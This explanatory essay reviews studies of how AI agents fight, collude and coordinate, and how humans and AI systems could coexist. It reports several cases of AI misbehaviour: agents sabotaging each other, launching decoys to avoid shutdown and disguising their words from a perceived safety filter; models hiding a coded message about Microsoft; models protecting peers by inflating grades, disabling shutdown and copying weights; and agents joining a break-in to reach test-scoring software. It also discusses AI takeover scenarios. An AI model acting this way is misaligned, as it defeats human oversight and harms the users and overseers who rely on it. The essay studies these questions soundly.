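The sabotage looks like hostility as a means to an end. Each agent attacked because the others were in its way, and nothing in the episodes requires spite to explain it. The agents also misjudged each other, since all of them were following orders and none had set out to obstruct anyone. In the episodes that ended well, agents often worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and then stopped escalating.

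This resembles the Hobbesian trap, where fear of attack leads to war. But the agents' tasks were still incompatible after the misunderstanding cleared up, so the truces also required the agents to be willing to leave their tasks unfinished. Anthropic suspects that considering what other agents are thinking matters, as does having the judgement to defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the goals of others.

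The models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A more direct test would be to tell the agents about each other's instructions at the start and see whether the sabotage disappeared. Training is another possible explanation. A forum post about the study, also called *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, speculates that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, the truces are evidence that developers can teach this behaviour, and weaker evidence that it comes with greater capability.

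An agent that receives an offer of a truce also has to decide whether to believe it. Anthropic tested a related skill by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could detect lies from contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A model that is easily fooled would be a poor judge of a rival's promises, although the scouts in this test were scripted and there was no negotiation.

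### How often this happens in use

The 98% figure doesn't measure how often AI agents fight or make peace in ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers chose tasks that were certain to clash and gave every agent enough control over the shared machine to lock out the others. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* compares the set-up to a stress test. Every agent was also a Claude model facing copies of itself. A Mythos 5 agent that apologised to a less reflective model might get locked out.

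Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes one such case from internal use. A software fault sometimes started several agents in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. The agents were solving maths problems, so their tasks didn't conflict. Many still shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by launching decoys.

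Some of these agents also mistook the attacker for a safety filter that read their reasoning and killed their programs whenever it found certain keywords, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. As in the planned experiment, agents that didn't know why their work kept failing assumed that something was acting against them.

Anthropic calls these fights very rare. In its monitoring, it found them less often than other lapses, such as getting around restrictions to complete a user's task, which appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. But most of those responses presumably came from agents that had no rival in their workspace. Agents that do have a rival could fight much more often, and that rate will matter more as companies run more agents side by side.

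### Whether more capable agents fight less

Nine years earlier, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied a simpler version of this question. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on two games. In one of them, Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn a point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, so its only use is to keep a rival away from the apples.

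After 40 million steps of training, agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce and less so where apples were plentiful. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. Suppose an agent can collect at most eight apples while its rival is away. If eight apples grow in that time, an even split would give it four, so removing the rival gains it up to four more. If 20 grow, the agent gets eight either way, and aiming at the rival wastes time. The agents' goal had no upper limit, but the limit on how fast they could collect apples had the same effect as a goal that could be satisfied.

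Leibo and colleagues found that agents which gave more weight to later rewards fired more often, except where apples were so abundant that even these agents had nothing to gain by attacking. The weight given to later rewards matters because a successful attack pays off only afterwards.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour, were more aggressive in Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples. This was true however scarce the apples were. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and a capture earns more if both are nearby. Larger networks cooperated more in this game.

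Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. Collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on the other agent, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without paying much attention to its partner, while hunting together takes coordination. Larger networks had more capacity to learn the harder behaviour, which was fighting in the apple game and cooperating in Wolfpack.

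These were tiny networks that learned by trial and error and treated each other as part of the environment, so they couldn't reason about why a rival was firing at them. (*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses the same game to test strategies produced by language models.) But the explanation fits Anthropic's results fairly well. Locking out a rival and negotiating a truce both take skill, and the Mythos models were good at both. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and may use force sooner.

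### When copies get along

Copies of Claude also cooperated readily when doing so served their goals. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, with the same wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise their own profit. In the standard theory of such a market, a seller charging 15 loses its customers to one charging 14.99, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 10. But when the agents could send private messages, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

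The agents kept matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board after the researchers removed every direct channel. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, since competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same, so the important measure is how far the price stays above cost.

The agents in the pricing game pursued their own interests, but they had more to gain from restraint than the agents fighting over the backend. Every seller could earn more at the customers' expense if prices stayed high, whereas only one language could be used for the backend. Whether copies of a model fight or collude seems to depend heavily on their incentives.

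With a shared goal, the newer models mostly kept out of each other's way. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together over 12 hours. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared work. (All the games were bad.)

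Working separately is often sensible, and a swarm can divide up a job well if the job's parts are independent. In another of Anthropic's tests, 45 copies of Mythos Preview that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects. Copies working alone found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computing and had to search a narrower area. Within that area, the two approaches were about equally efficient.

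### How alike copies get in each other's way

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started work at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When a swarm was asked to make something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and those agents failed in similar ways even though they could talk to each other.

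Competition between AI agents can be as wasteful as a fight. In one experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, up to 30 a second from a single program. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. This didn't require any hostility, since each agent was only trying to get its own jobs done.

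*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examines a smaller case. Nine agents each choose between two services without seeing the others' choices. Service A can complete six jobs and service B can complete two, so together they can complete eight. The agents have identical prompts, and in one version they all see a record that A has recently completed a job. If all nine therefore choose A, they complete only six jobs and leave B idle. If each agent instead chose at random, with an 81% chance of picking A, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

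Similar agents can also fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### One agent for each user

Most people who share a budget or a calendar don't have completely incompatible goals, so some compromise would suit them fairly well. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether AI agents acting for such people would find it. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and used five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served every user with a team that had a separate agent for each user.

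In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario there, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens but only 100 million are available, so some jobs have to wait. In the second setting, not all the software changes in a queue can be ready before a release. In the third, a fully booked clinic has to move routine patients to make room for urgent ones.

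The table compares teams whose agents could exchange messages. Scores for the budget and the queue are percentages of the best achievable value. Scores for the clinic are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time and displaced a patient who then got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
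| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Much of the loss came from inaction. In the budget setting, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. For one of the GPT-5.6 models, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Communication didn't always help. Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange messages got only 7% of the achievable value from the budget, but in the clinic, where agents could see shared patient notes, silent Opus 5 teams did better than those that exchanged messages.

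Some agents attacked each other's work. In the budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human ones. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that Anthropic's results for Claude may not carry over to agents from other companies.

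Episodes with these takeovers usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without them. One plausible reason is that stopping a minor job frees computing for an important one. This helps the group, but the user who loses the job had no say in it. Agreeing to drop the same job would have freed just as much computing.

The easiest remedies changed the rules the agents worked under. In the budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. This improved results at every team size, and when the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent serving everyone. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on whatever they heard raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%.

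In the fourth setting, agents handled group orders and bookings in which one user made a specific request, such as paying a larger share so that others could pay less. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. In 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one edit overrode the request. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached the text the agent was working from when it ordered.

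Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a check in the ordering software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check. Many of these users had lost out because an agent placed the order before reading their requests.

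## Whether AI systems would side with one another against humans

If humans and several AI systems with different goals all want the same resources, the outcome for humans depends partly on who allies with whom. The AIs might fight until only one is left, make a deal among themselves that excludes humans, or hold one another back, which could protect humans too. All three predictions have defenders, and none assumes that the AIs care about people.

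### War among the AIs

The argument that AI systems would fight one another starts from goals with no upper limit. An AI that wants to turn all matter into paperclips threatens humans, but it equally threatens an AI that wants to turn all matter into pencils, because neither can have all the matter while the other survives. Even a new version of the same AI can be a rival. If developers change a system's goal from blue paperclips to red ones, the old version gains nothing from the new version's success, so it has a reason to sabotage its replacement.

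On this view, an AI that means to overpower humans may reduce its chances by waiting, because new rivals appear each year. Suppose there is only one such AI now, and its 1% chance of defeating humans doubles every year. If it succeeds, it then has to beat every other AI in existence, and all of them have equal chances. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, there will be about 3.4 of them in three years, and its overall chance will be 8% / 3.4, or about 2.4%, so it should wait. If the number triples each year, there will be 27 and its chance will be only 0.3%, so it does best to attack now, although it will almost certainly fail. Humans would then see many clumsy attacks by weak AIs and would have time to react.

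Rivalry would also give AIs a reason to inform on each other. An AI that exposes another's plot gains human trust and gets rid of a competitor.

AIs with unlimited goals need not fight to the end. Even if two AIs can always use more matter, they can divide it and avoid the losses of a war, unless they can't credibly commit to the division. The prediction of total war therefore depends on AIs being bad at making reliable promises. Such a war would still endanger people, who live among the power stations and data centres that the AIs would be fighting over.

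### A deal that leaves humans out

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to be very good at making binding promises. *AGI Ruin* predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals, sharing a world with humanity, would cooperate with each other but not with humans. They wouldn't need to like each other, because their agreements would rest on reasoning about each other's code. Humans can't do this, so they couldn't take part.

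History gives some support to the prediction that AI systems with diverging goals would side with one another against humans. Russia and Japan both sent troops to China in 1900 to help put down the Boxer uprising, then went to war with each other four years later. European powers fought one another for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves with little fighting between them, and their rivalry did very little to protect the people who lived there.

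A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* makes the same point with an imaginary case. The leader of a developing country tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. But the nations communicate better with each other than with the leader, and they quickly see through the scheme.

Weaker parties sometimes survive between rivals. Siam kept its independence while Britain and France colonised its neighbours, partly because both powers found a buffer between their colonies useful. Siam still gave up a good deal of territory to each. But its diplomats could understand a treaty with France as well as the British could, and Yudkowsky argues that humans will lack this ability when they deal with superintelligences.

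The argument is much weaker for AIs that can't yet read each other's code, including today's neural networks. These systems might well fail to cooperate against humans. A defender of Yudkowsky's position can accept this and ask what humans would do with the extra time, since weak AIs failing to cooperate wouldn't protect humans from stronger ones a few years later.

### Rivalry as protection

The most hopeful of the three predictions comes from a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. Duettmann (2024) presents an updated version in *Gaming the Future*. The chapter on AI, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, takes the United States Constitution as its model. The framers gave each institution limited powers and set the institutions against each other because they didn't count on any of them having good aims. They accepted that this would make government slower.

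The chapter proposes doing the same with AIs. An AI that is a small part of a large economy gains from rules that let it trade with everyone else, so it has a reason to defend those rules against any AI that tries to seize power. If the rules allow only voluntary trade, an AI's desire for resources does no harm, because the AI can get them only by offering others something they want. Humans would be safe without anyone having to work out what values a superintelligence should have.

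The chapter also argues that trying to build a single dominant AI is dangerous even if the attempt fails. A nuclear-armed state that believes a rival is about to gain control of the world has a reason to strike first, whether or not the belief is true. A world of many AIs would avoid this danger as long as none of them seemed about to take over.

The Foresight Institute recognises two limits to its proposal. An entity that grows nearly as large as the rest of the world may no longer need the rules. AIs might also "out-cooperate" humans because they are better at making binding commitments.

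AIs may also be able to conspire while humans are watching. The chapter describes a study in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. They told it it could talk about the weather. When someone asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. This meant little to human observers, but a second AI recognized the warning and changed its investment advice.

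Secret cooperation between AIs is a serious problem for the comparison with the Constitution, which works partly because politicians find it hard to collude. If AIs can make agreements that humans can't detect or join, they might respect each other's rights and still govern people unchecked.

A plausible position between Yudkowsky's and the Foresight Institute's is that AIs would cooperate better with each other than with humans but wouldn't act as a single agent. Humans would then be in a position similar to that of cats today. Cats are very good at getting people to feed them and pay their vet bills. But people also coordinate to have cats neutered, and cats have no say in that, nor does competition among vets help them. Similarly, a better balance of power between human states would do little for chimpanzees.

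On this middle view, a lot depends on the period when AIs are roughly as capable as people. The AIs probably won't be able to merge their goals yet, and humans may still have enough bargaining power to influence what the AIs later agree on. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

### When humans hold the balance

A small model helps show when rivalry between AIs would give humans any influence. Two AIs, A and B, and humans each want a prize worth 1. Any party or coalition with more than half the total power can take the whole prize. Total power is 21 in both cases below, so a winner needs more than 10.5.

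| Who acts together | A has 10, B has 10, humans have 1 | A has 12, B has 8, humans have 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 10, loses | 12, wins |
| A and B | 20, wins | 20, wins |
| A and humans | 11, wins | 13, wins |
| B and humans | 11, wins | 9, loses |

When the AIs are equally strong, no party can win alone, but any two can win together. Humans are then as pivotal as either AI, despite having a tenth of its strength. If the balance between the AIs shifts so that A has 12, while human strength stays the same, A can win alone and human support makes no difference.

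With two AIs, the weaker AI and humans can together stop the stronger one only if the gap between the AIs is no larger than the strength of humans. This makes human influence fragile. Suppose AIs A and B each start with a strength of 10 and humans have a strength of 1. If A grows by 5% per generation while B and humans stay the same, A reaches 11.025 after two generations. B and humans have a combined strength of 11, so A can then defeat both.

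Adding more AIs doesn't necessarily help humans. If three AIs each have strength 10 and humans have strength 1, any two AIs have 20 of the total 31 and can win. One AI and humans have only 11, so no coalition needs humans to win. If Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences were exactly equal in strength, humans could break a tie between two groups of ten. Adding a 21st of the same strength would make such ties impossible and remove that influence.

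Even when humans are pivotal, no coalition is stable. Suppose AI systems A and B agree to take half the prize each. Humans, who would otherwise get nothing, can offer A 60% and keep 40%, which leaves both A and humans better off. B now has nothing, so it can offer humans 50% to change sides and keep the other 50%. A is then left out and can make B a better offer, and so on.

The bidding never has to stop, because no division is safe from a better offer. To be safe, a division would have to give every pair at least the 1 that the pair could take by acting together:

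*x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 1, *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>H</sub> ≥ 1 and *x*<sub>B</sub> + *x*<sub>H</sub> ≥ 1,

where the *x*'s are the shares of A, B and humans. Adding up the three conditions counts each share twice, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5. But the whole prize is worth only 1.

The bidding stops if two parties can make a binding deal. If A and B merge their goals in a joint successor before humans can make an offer, humans get nothing, even though they were as pivotal as either AI. The example supports Yudkowsky if AIs can make binding deals with each other but humans can't make them with anyone. If nobody can make binding deals, humans are as likely as the AIs to be in the winning coalition.

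Joining the winning coalition may not be enough to protect humans, though. If they help A destroy B, they then have a strength of 1 against A's 10, and A can take back whatever it promised them. An alliance of A and B has less of this problem because the two AIs are still evenly matched after defeating humans, so each can resist if the other breaks the deal.

Humans would therefore do better to preserve both AIs and side with whichever one is attacked. An attack by either AI would then set 10 against 11. This is the Foresight Institute's idea of checks and balances on a very small scale. It works only if the AIs stay almost equal, humans can tell which AI started the fight, and the AIs don't make a deal with each other first.

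The model represents power as a single number and leaves out the damage that fighting does. A human strength of 1 is also far too low for today, when people still control the processors and electricity that AIs run on. Humans could lose that advantage by handing control to AIs, even if no AI attacked them.

### Models that protect other models

Under the coalition model, AIs choose allies purely for what they can gain. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reported behaviour that looked more like loyalty in tests of eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model had to assess another AI's work or manage the files that held that AI's weights. If the model did the job properly, the other AI would be shut down or lose its weights, and nobody asked the model to prevent this.

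All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. They gave it better marks than it deserved, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Some behaved properly only when they expected humans to be watching.

The models also had information about how well they had worked with the other AI before. A friendly peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and an unfriendly one 2.1. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of trials. Models also protected unfriendly peers, but less.

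Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open about protecting its peer. It refused tasks that would shut the peer down, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Having a peer also made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and in 1% without one.

The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". Critics doubt the second suggestion. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models learn from human writing and people tend to protect each other, so the models may only be imitating them. The safety researcher Peter Wallich thinks the study treats AIs too much like people and that the models are "just doing weird things".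 Others suspect that the models could tell they were being tested.

Potter replies that the study never claimed the models have a genuine motive to protect their peers. "Peer-preservation" describes what happens, whatever the reason. That is a fair defence of the study, but it leaves open whether AIs would side with one another against humans.

An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested this more directly. It repeated the experiments with five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with more protection for friendlier peers. The researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a bad assessment, and kept the relationship history the same. Across the four models they tested, the human and the AI got about the same protection. If the models were loyal to AIs as such, they should have protected the human less.

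The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. The replication's figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. Longer reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally did it more than larger ones, so the behaviour doesn't seem to simply increase with capability.

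An AI that won't report another AI's failures can't be relied on to keep it in check, even if it would be just as lenient toward a human. Axios quotes Dawn Song, who led the research, as warning that in this case "the entire oversight architecture breaks".

### Why AI agents help each other

An AI that helps another AI at humans' expense might be acting out of solidarity, favouring other AIs because they are AIs. It might also be cooperating because both want the same thing, or because their training gave them the same habits. These explanations imply different behaviour in a real conflict. Solidarity should survive a clash of interests between the AIs, while cooperation on a shared goal should end when the goal no longer suits one of them. Shared habits should be strongest among copies of one model and could lead to either cooperation or conflict.

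The evidence that AI systems would side with one another is weak. In Potter's scenarios, the other AI did not obstruct any of the model's own goals, so the model gave up little by protecting it. When Anthropic gave Claude agents incompatible tasks, they readily sabotaged each other. If the agents were strongly loyal to other AIs, there should have been less sabotage, especially among exact copies.

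The largest known case of AI agents working together against humans' wishes is explained more by a common task than by a desire to help one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 appeared to want information about the software that would score their tests, while 21 appeared to be motivated at least partly by helping their peers.

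Every agent was trying to get past the same scoring system, so information that helped one could help them all. They could share it without disliking humans or feeling loyal to other AIs, just as the Claude sellers could agree on minimum prices without disliking their customers. The agents would have had less reason to share what they found if they had been competing for a single prize.

But a shared task doesn't explain why so many agents were ready to join in what others had started. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI attributes this partly to having trained its models to work as subordinates to a coordinating agent, which it believes made them more willing to defer to other agents. An agent with this habit might treat an unfamiliar agent's request on a message board much like an instruction from its own coordinator. Some agents also justified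 continuing the attack on the grounds that their peers were already doing it.

Like OpenAI's agents, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 have coordinated without permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that they had used public code repositories to do so between separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training to OpenAI's, but this is unconfirmed.

Training can also turn agents against each other. Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents and gave it business-specific training. Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals in a simulated market of competing vending-machine businesses. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. So whether AIs side with each other depends partly on developers' choices, and developers sometimes don't foresee the consequences.

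Shared training makes it less likely that any AI in a group would report the others. Suppose each of 20 AIs has a 5% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 95%. According to Anderson, there is no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents tried to report or stop the attack. Part of the reason may be that agents seem to have found the message board mostly when they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the ones most likely to object may never have seen it.

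Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different AI model, preferably one from a different family, which makes the monitor less likely to fail in the same way and at the same moment as the agents. This wouldn't remove the leniency that Potter and colleagues found, since models from several companies protected their peers.

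## On what terms humans and AI systems could coexist

Humans can't count on AI systems to hold each other back, so peace may have to depend on an AI having its own reasons to leave people alone. Even an AI that has different goals and doesn't care about anyone might do so because it gains more from trading with people than from robbing them, because robbing them is too risky, or because it is too far away for robbing them to be worth the effort.

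### Why both sides would attack first

Goldstein, the philosopher who expects bargaining between humans and AIs to fail, has proposed a possible remedy with the law professor Peter Salib. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. The developer can delete or retrain the system at will and has a commercial reason to do so. For example, a system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If the AI resisted, the police and the courts would back the developer, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

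In a game between humans and AI systems, each side either ignores or attacks the other. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching off or retraining an AI counts as one.

| | Other side ignores | Other side attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff from ignoring | 3,000 | 0 |
| Own payoff from attacking | 5,000 | 1,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have got from peace. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to switch it off and has nothing more to lose.

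A right not to be deleted seems like an obvious fix. Suppose the law forbids the worst treatment of AIs but still lets humans make them work. An AI that obeys then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

Salib and Goldstein reject this fix because it is fragile. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and the AI would have only 3,999 to share when the AI obeyed. The AI would need more than 1,000 of that to stay peaceful, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division would work. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, since treating it better would reduce the humans' share. Nor could humans safely stop exploiting the AI, because it could then get 5,000 by attacking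 them.

### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to fight, because no court would be left after a successful attack, but they can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Property rights would stop its developer from confiscating the computing time, and the right to sue would discourage people from damaging the AI to get better terms.

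Each honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without a court, a buyer who took the goods and kept the money would get 5 and leave the seller with nothing, so nobody would trade and each side would get only 1. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, cheating yields only 2. After 1,667 honest exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

The model questionably sets an attacker's total at 5,000 however much it has already earned from trade, though a real attacker would presumably keep its earlier profits. The choice to attack should depend on the trade still to come. If fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain, attacking a peaceful partner yields more than continuing to trade. If both sides knew when trade would end, each would want to attack shortly before that point, then a little earlier to strike first, and so on back to the first exchange. Salib and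 Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

Impatience is also a bigger problem than they suggest. They say that if later exchanges count for less, the two sides will in general just need more of them. But if each exchange counts *γ* times as much as the one before, trading for ever is worth

3 / (1 − *γ*),

which exceeds 5,000 only if *γ* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3,000, and no number of them is enough. A larger volume of trade would help a lot. If each round brought 100 contracts instead of one, *γ* would only have to be above 0.94, and Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of contracts.

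Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so it does better to attack if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If future trade is worth 14,000, the threshold rises to 90%.

Trust therefore matters as well as profit, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early. While AIs are weak, humans could take their work without paying for it. Paying anyway is a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate, and it is more believable than a promise made once the AIs are dangerous.

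Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can reduce hostility. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Also, in all these cases both sides were human and could expect to remain useful to each other.

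The game also treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend this partly by arguing that copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker if they coordinated, but copies of Claude with incompatible tasks sabotaged one another. If many AIs have different goals, an AI that robs humans can keep trading with the other AIs. Losing human customers might then hardly matter to it, unless the other AIs punish the robbery because they fear being robbed next.

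*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes terms that would give AI systems a reason to coexist peacefully. Every qualifying AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. The rules would protect AIs from each other as well as from humans. The paper leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves, which is a problem because the proposal guarantees hardware to each one.

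### Whether humans could keep an off-switch

An AI that owns its hardware might have a legal right to keep running. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the worry that such rights would outlaw the means of shutting down a dangerous system. It argues that human rights conflict all the time and courts know how to balance them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) says that people can take an AI offline temporarily without doing it permanent harm, which they can't do to a human prisoner.

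That answer makes sense for an AI that trusts the court. But an AI with a deadline would still be worse off if it were paused, and one that expected its developer to retrain it while it was offline would have the same reason to resist as before.

Salib and Goldstein would limit the rights they propose for AIs. They wouldn't let AIs improve or copy themselves without oversight, since either could quickly upset the balance of power. They would also deny AIs full privacy, because an AI could use it to develop new abilities unseen. They don't take a firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote.

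They also point out that an AI with property has something to lose, so fines and bans can deter it. The law could, for example, forbid it to buy weapons or political influence and require it to report how it uses its computing power. They would base the penalty on how much a violation helps the AI escape human control, since the violation may not have hurt anyone yet.

The rights could still backfire. An AI that would have attacked early, with a fair chance of losing, might instead trade for ten years, grow rich and attack when humans could no longer stop it. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk but reply that the early attack is nearly certain without rights. That claim depends on the payoffs they assumed at the start.

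### What comparative advantage guarantees

Trade keeps the peace between humans and AIs only as long as humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans still could, long after AIs become better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

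An AI that wants to find prime numbers but is short of processors may prefer to pay people to maintain its servers instead of spending processor time on controlling robots. Salib and Goldstein note that this argument for trade works only if humans don't use up much of whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If the AI were short of energy, it would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

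Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but not a living wage. Suppose a technician's daily work saves the AI an hour of processor time, which the AI values as much as 50 units of energy. If the technician needs 20 units a day to live, any wage between 20 and 50 supports the technician and benefits the AI. If processors become so plentiful that an hour of their time is worth only 5 units, the AI still gains by hiring the technician for 4. The technician still has a comparative advantage, but the wage is too low to live on.

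Salib and Goldstein expect human wages to rise, because the more an AI can do with an hour, the more it loses by spending that hour on maintenance a person could do. That may happen, but it depends on processors staying scarce, and an AI that could make them cheaply would push wages down.

People who still owned farms and power stations could feed themselves and trade with each other however little the AI paid them. But comparative advantage doesn't stop the AI from seizing what they own. Suppose all future trade with humans is worth 60 to the AI, their land is worth 100, and taking the land would end the trade. If taking it uses up resources worth 20, the AI gains 80, which is more than the 60 from trade, so it takes the land. If taking it uses up 50, the AI gains only 50 and prefers to trade. The land's safety therefore depends on how much the AI would use up by taking it, as well as on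 the value of the trade.

### Mutual dependence

An AI's dependence on humans can protect people without any new laws, by making a successful attack less rewarding. In the first game, a lone attacker gets 5,000 because it takes over everything that survives. If half of that value disappears when there are no human technicians to run the power stations, an AI that attacks alone gets only 2,500. Peace is worth 3,000, so the AI now prefers peace if it expects humans to be peaceful too.

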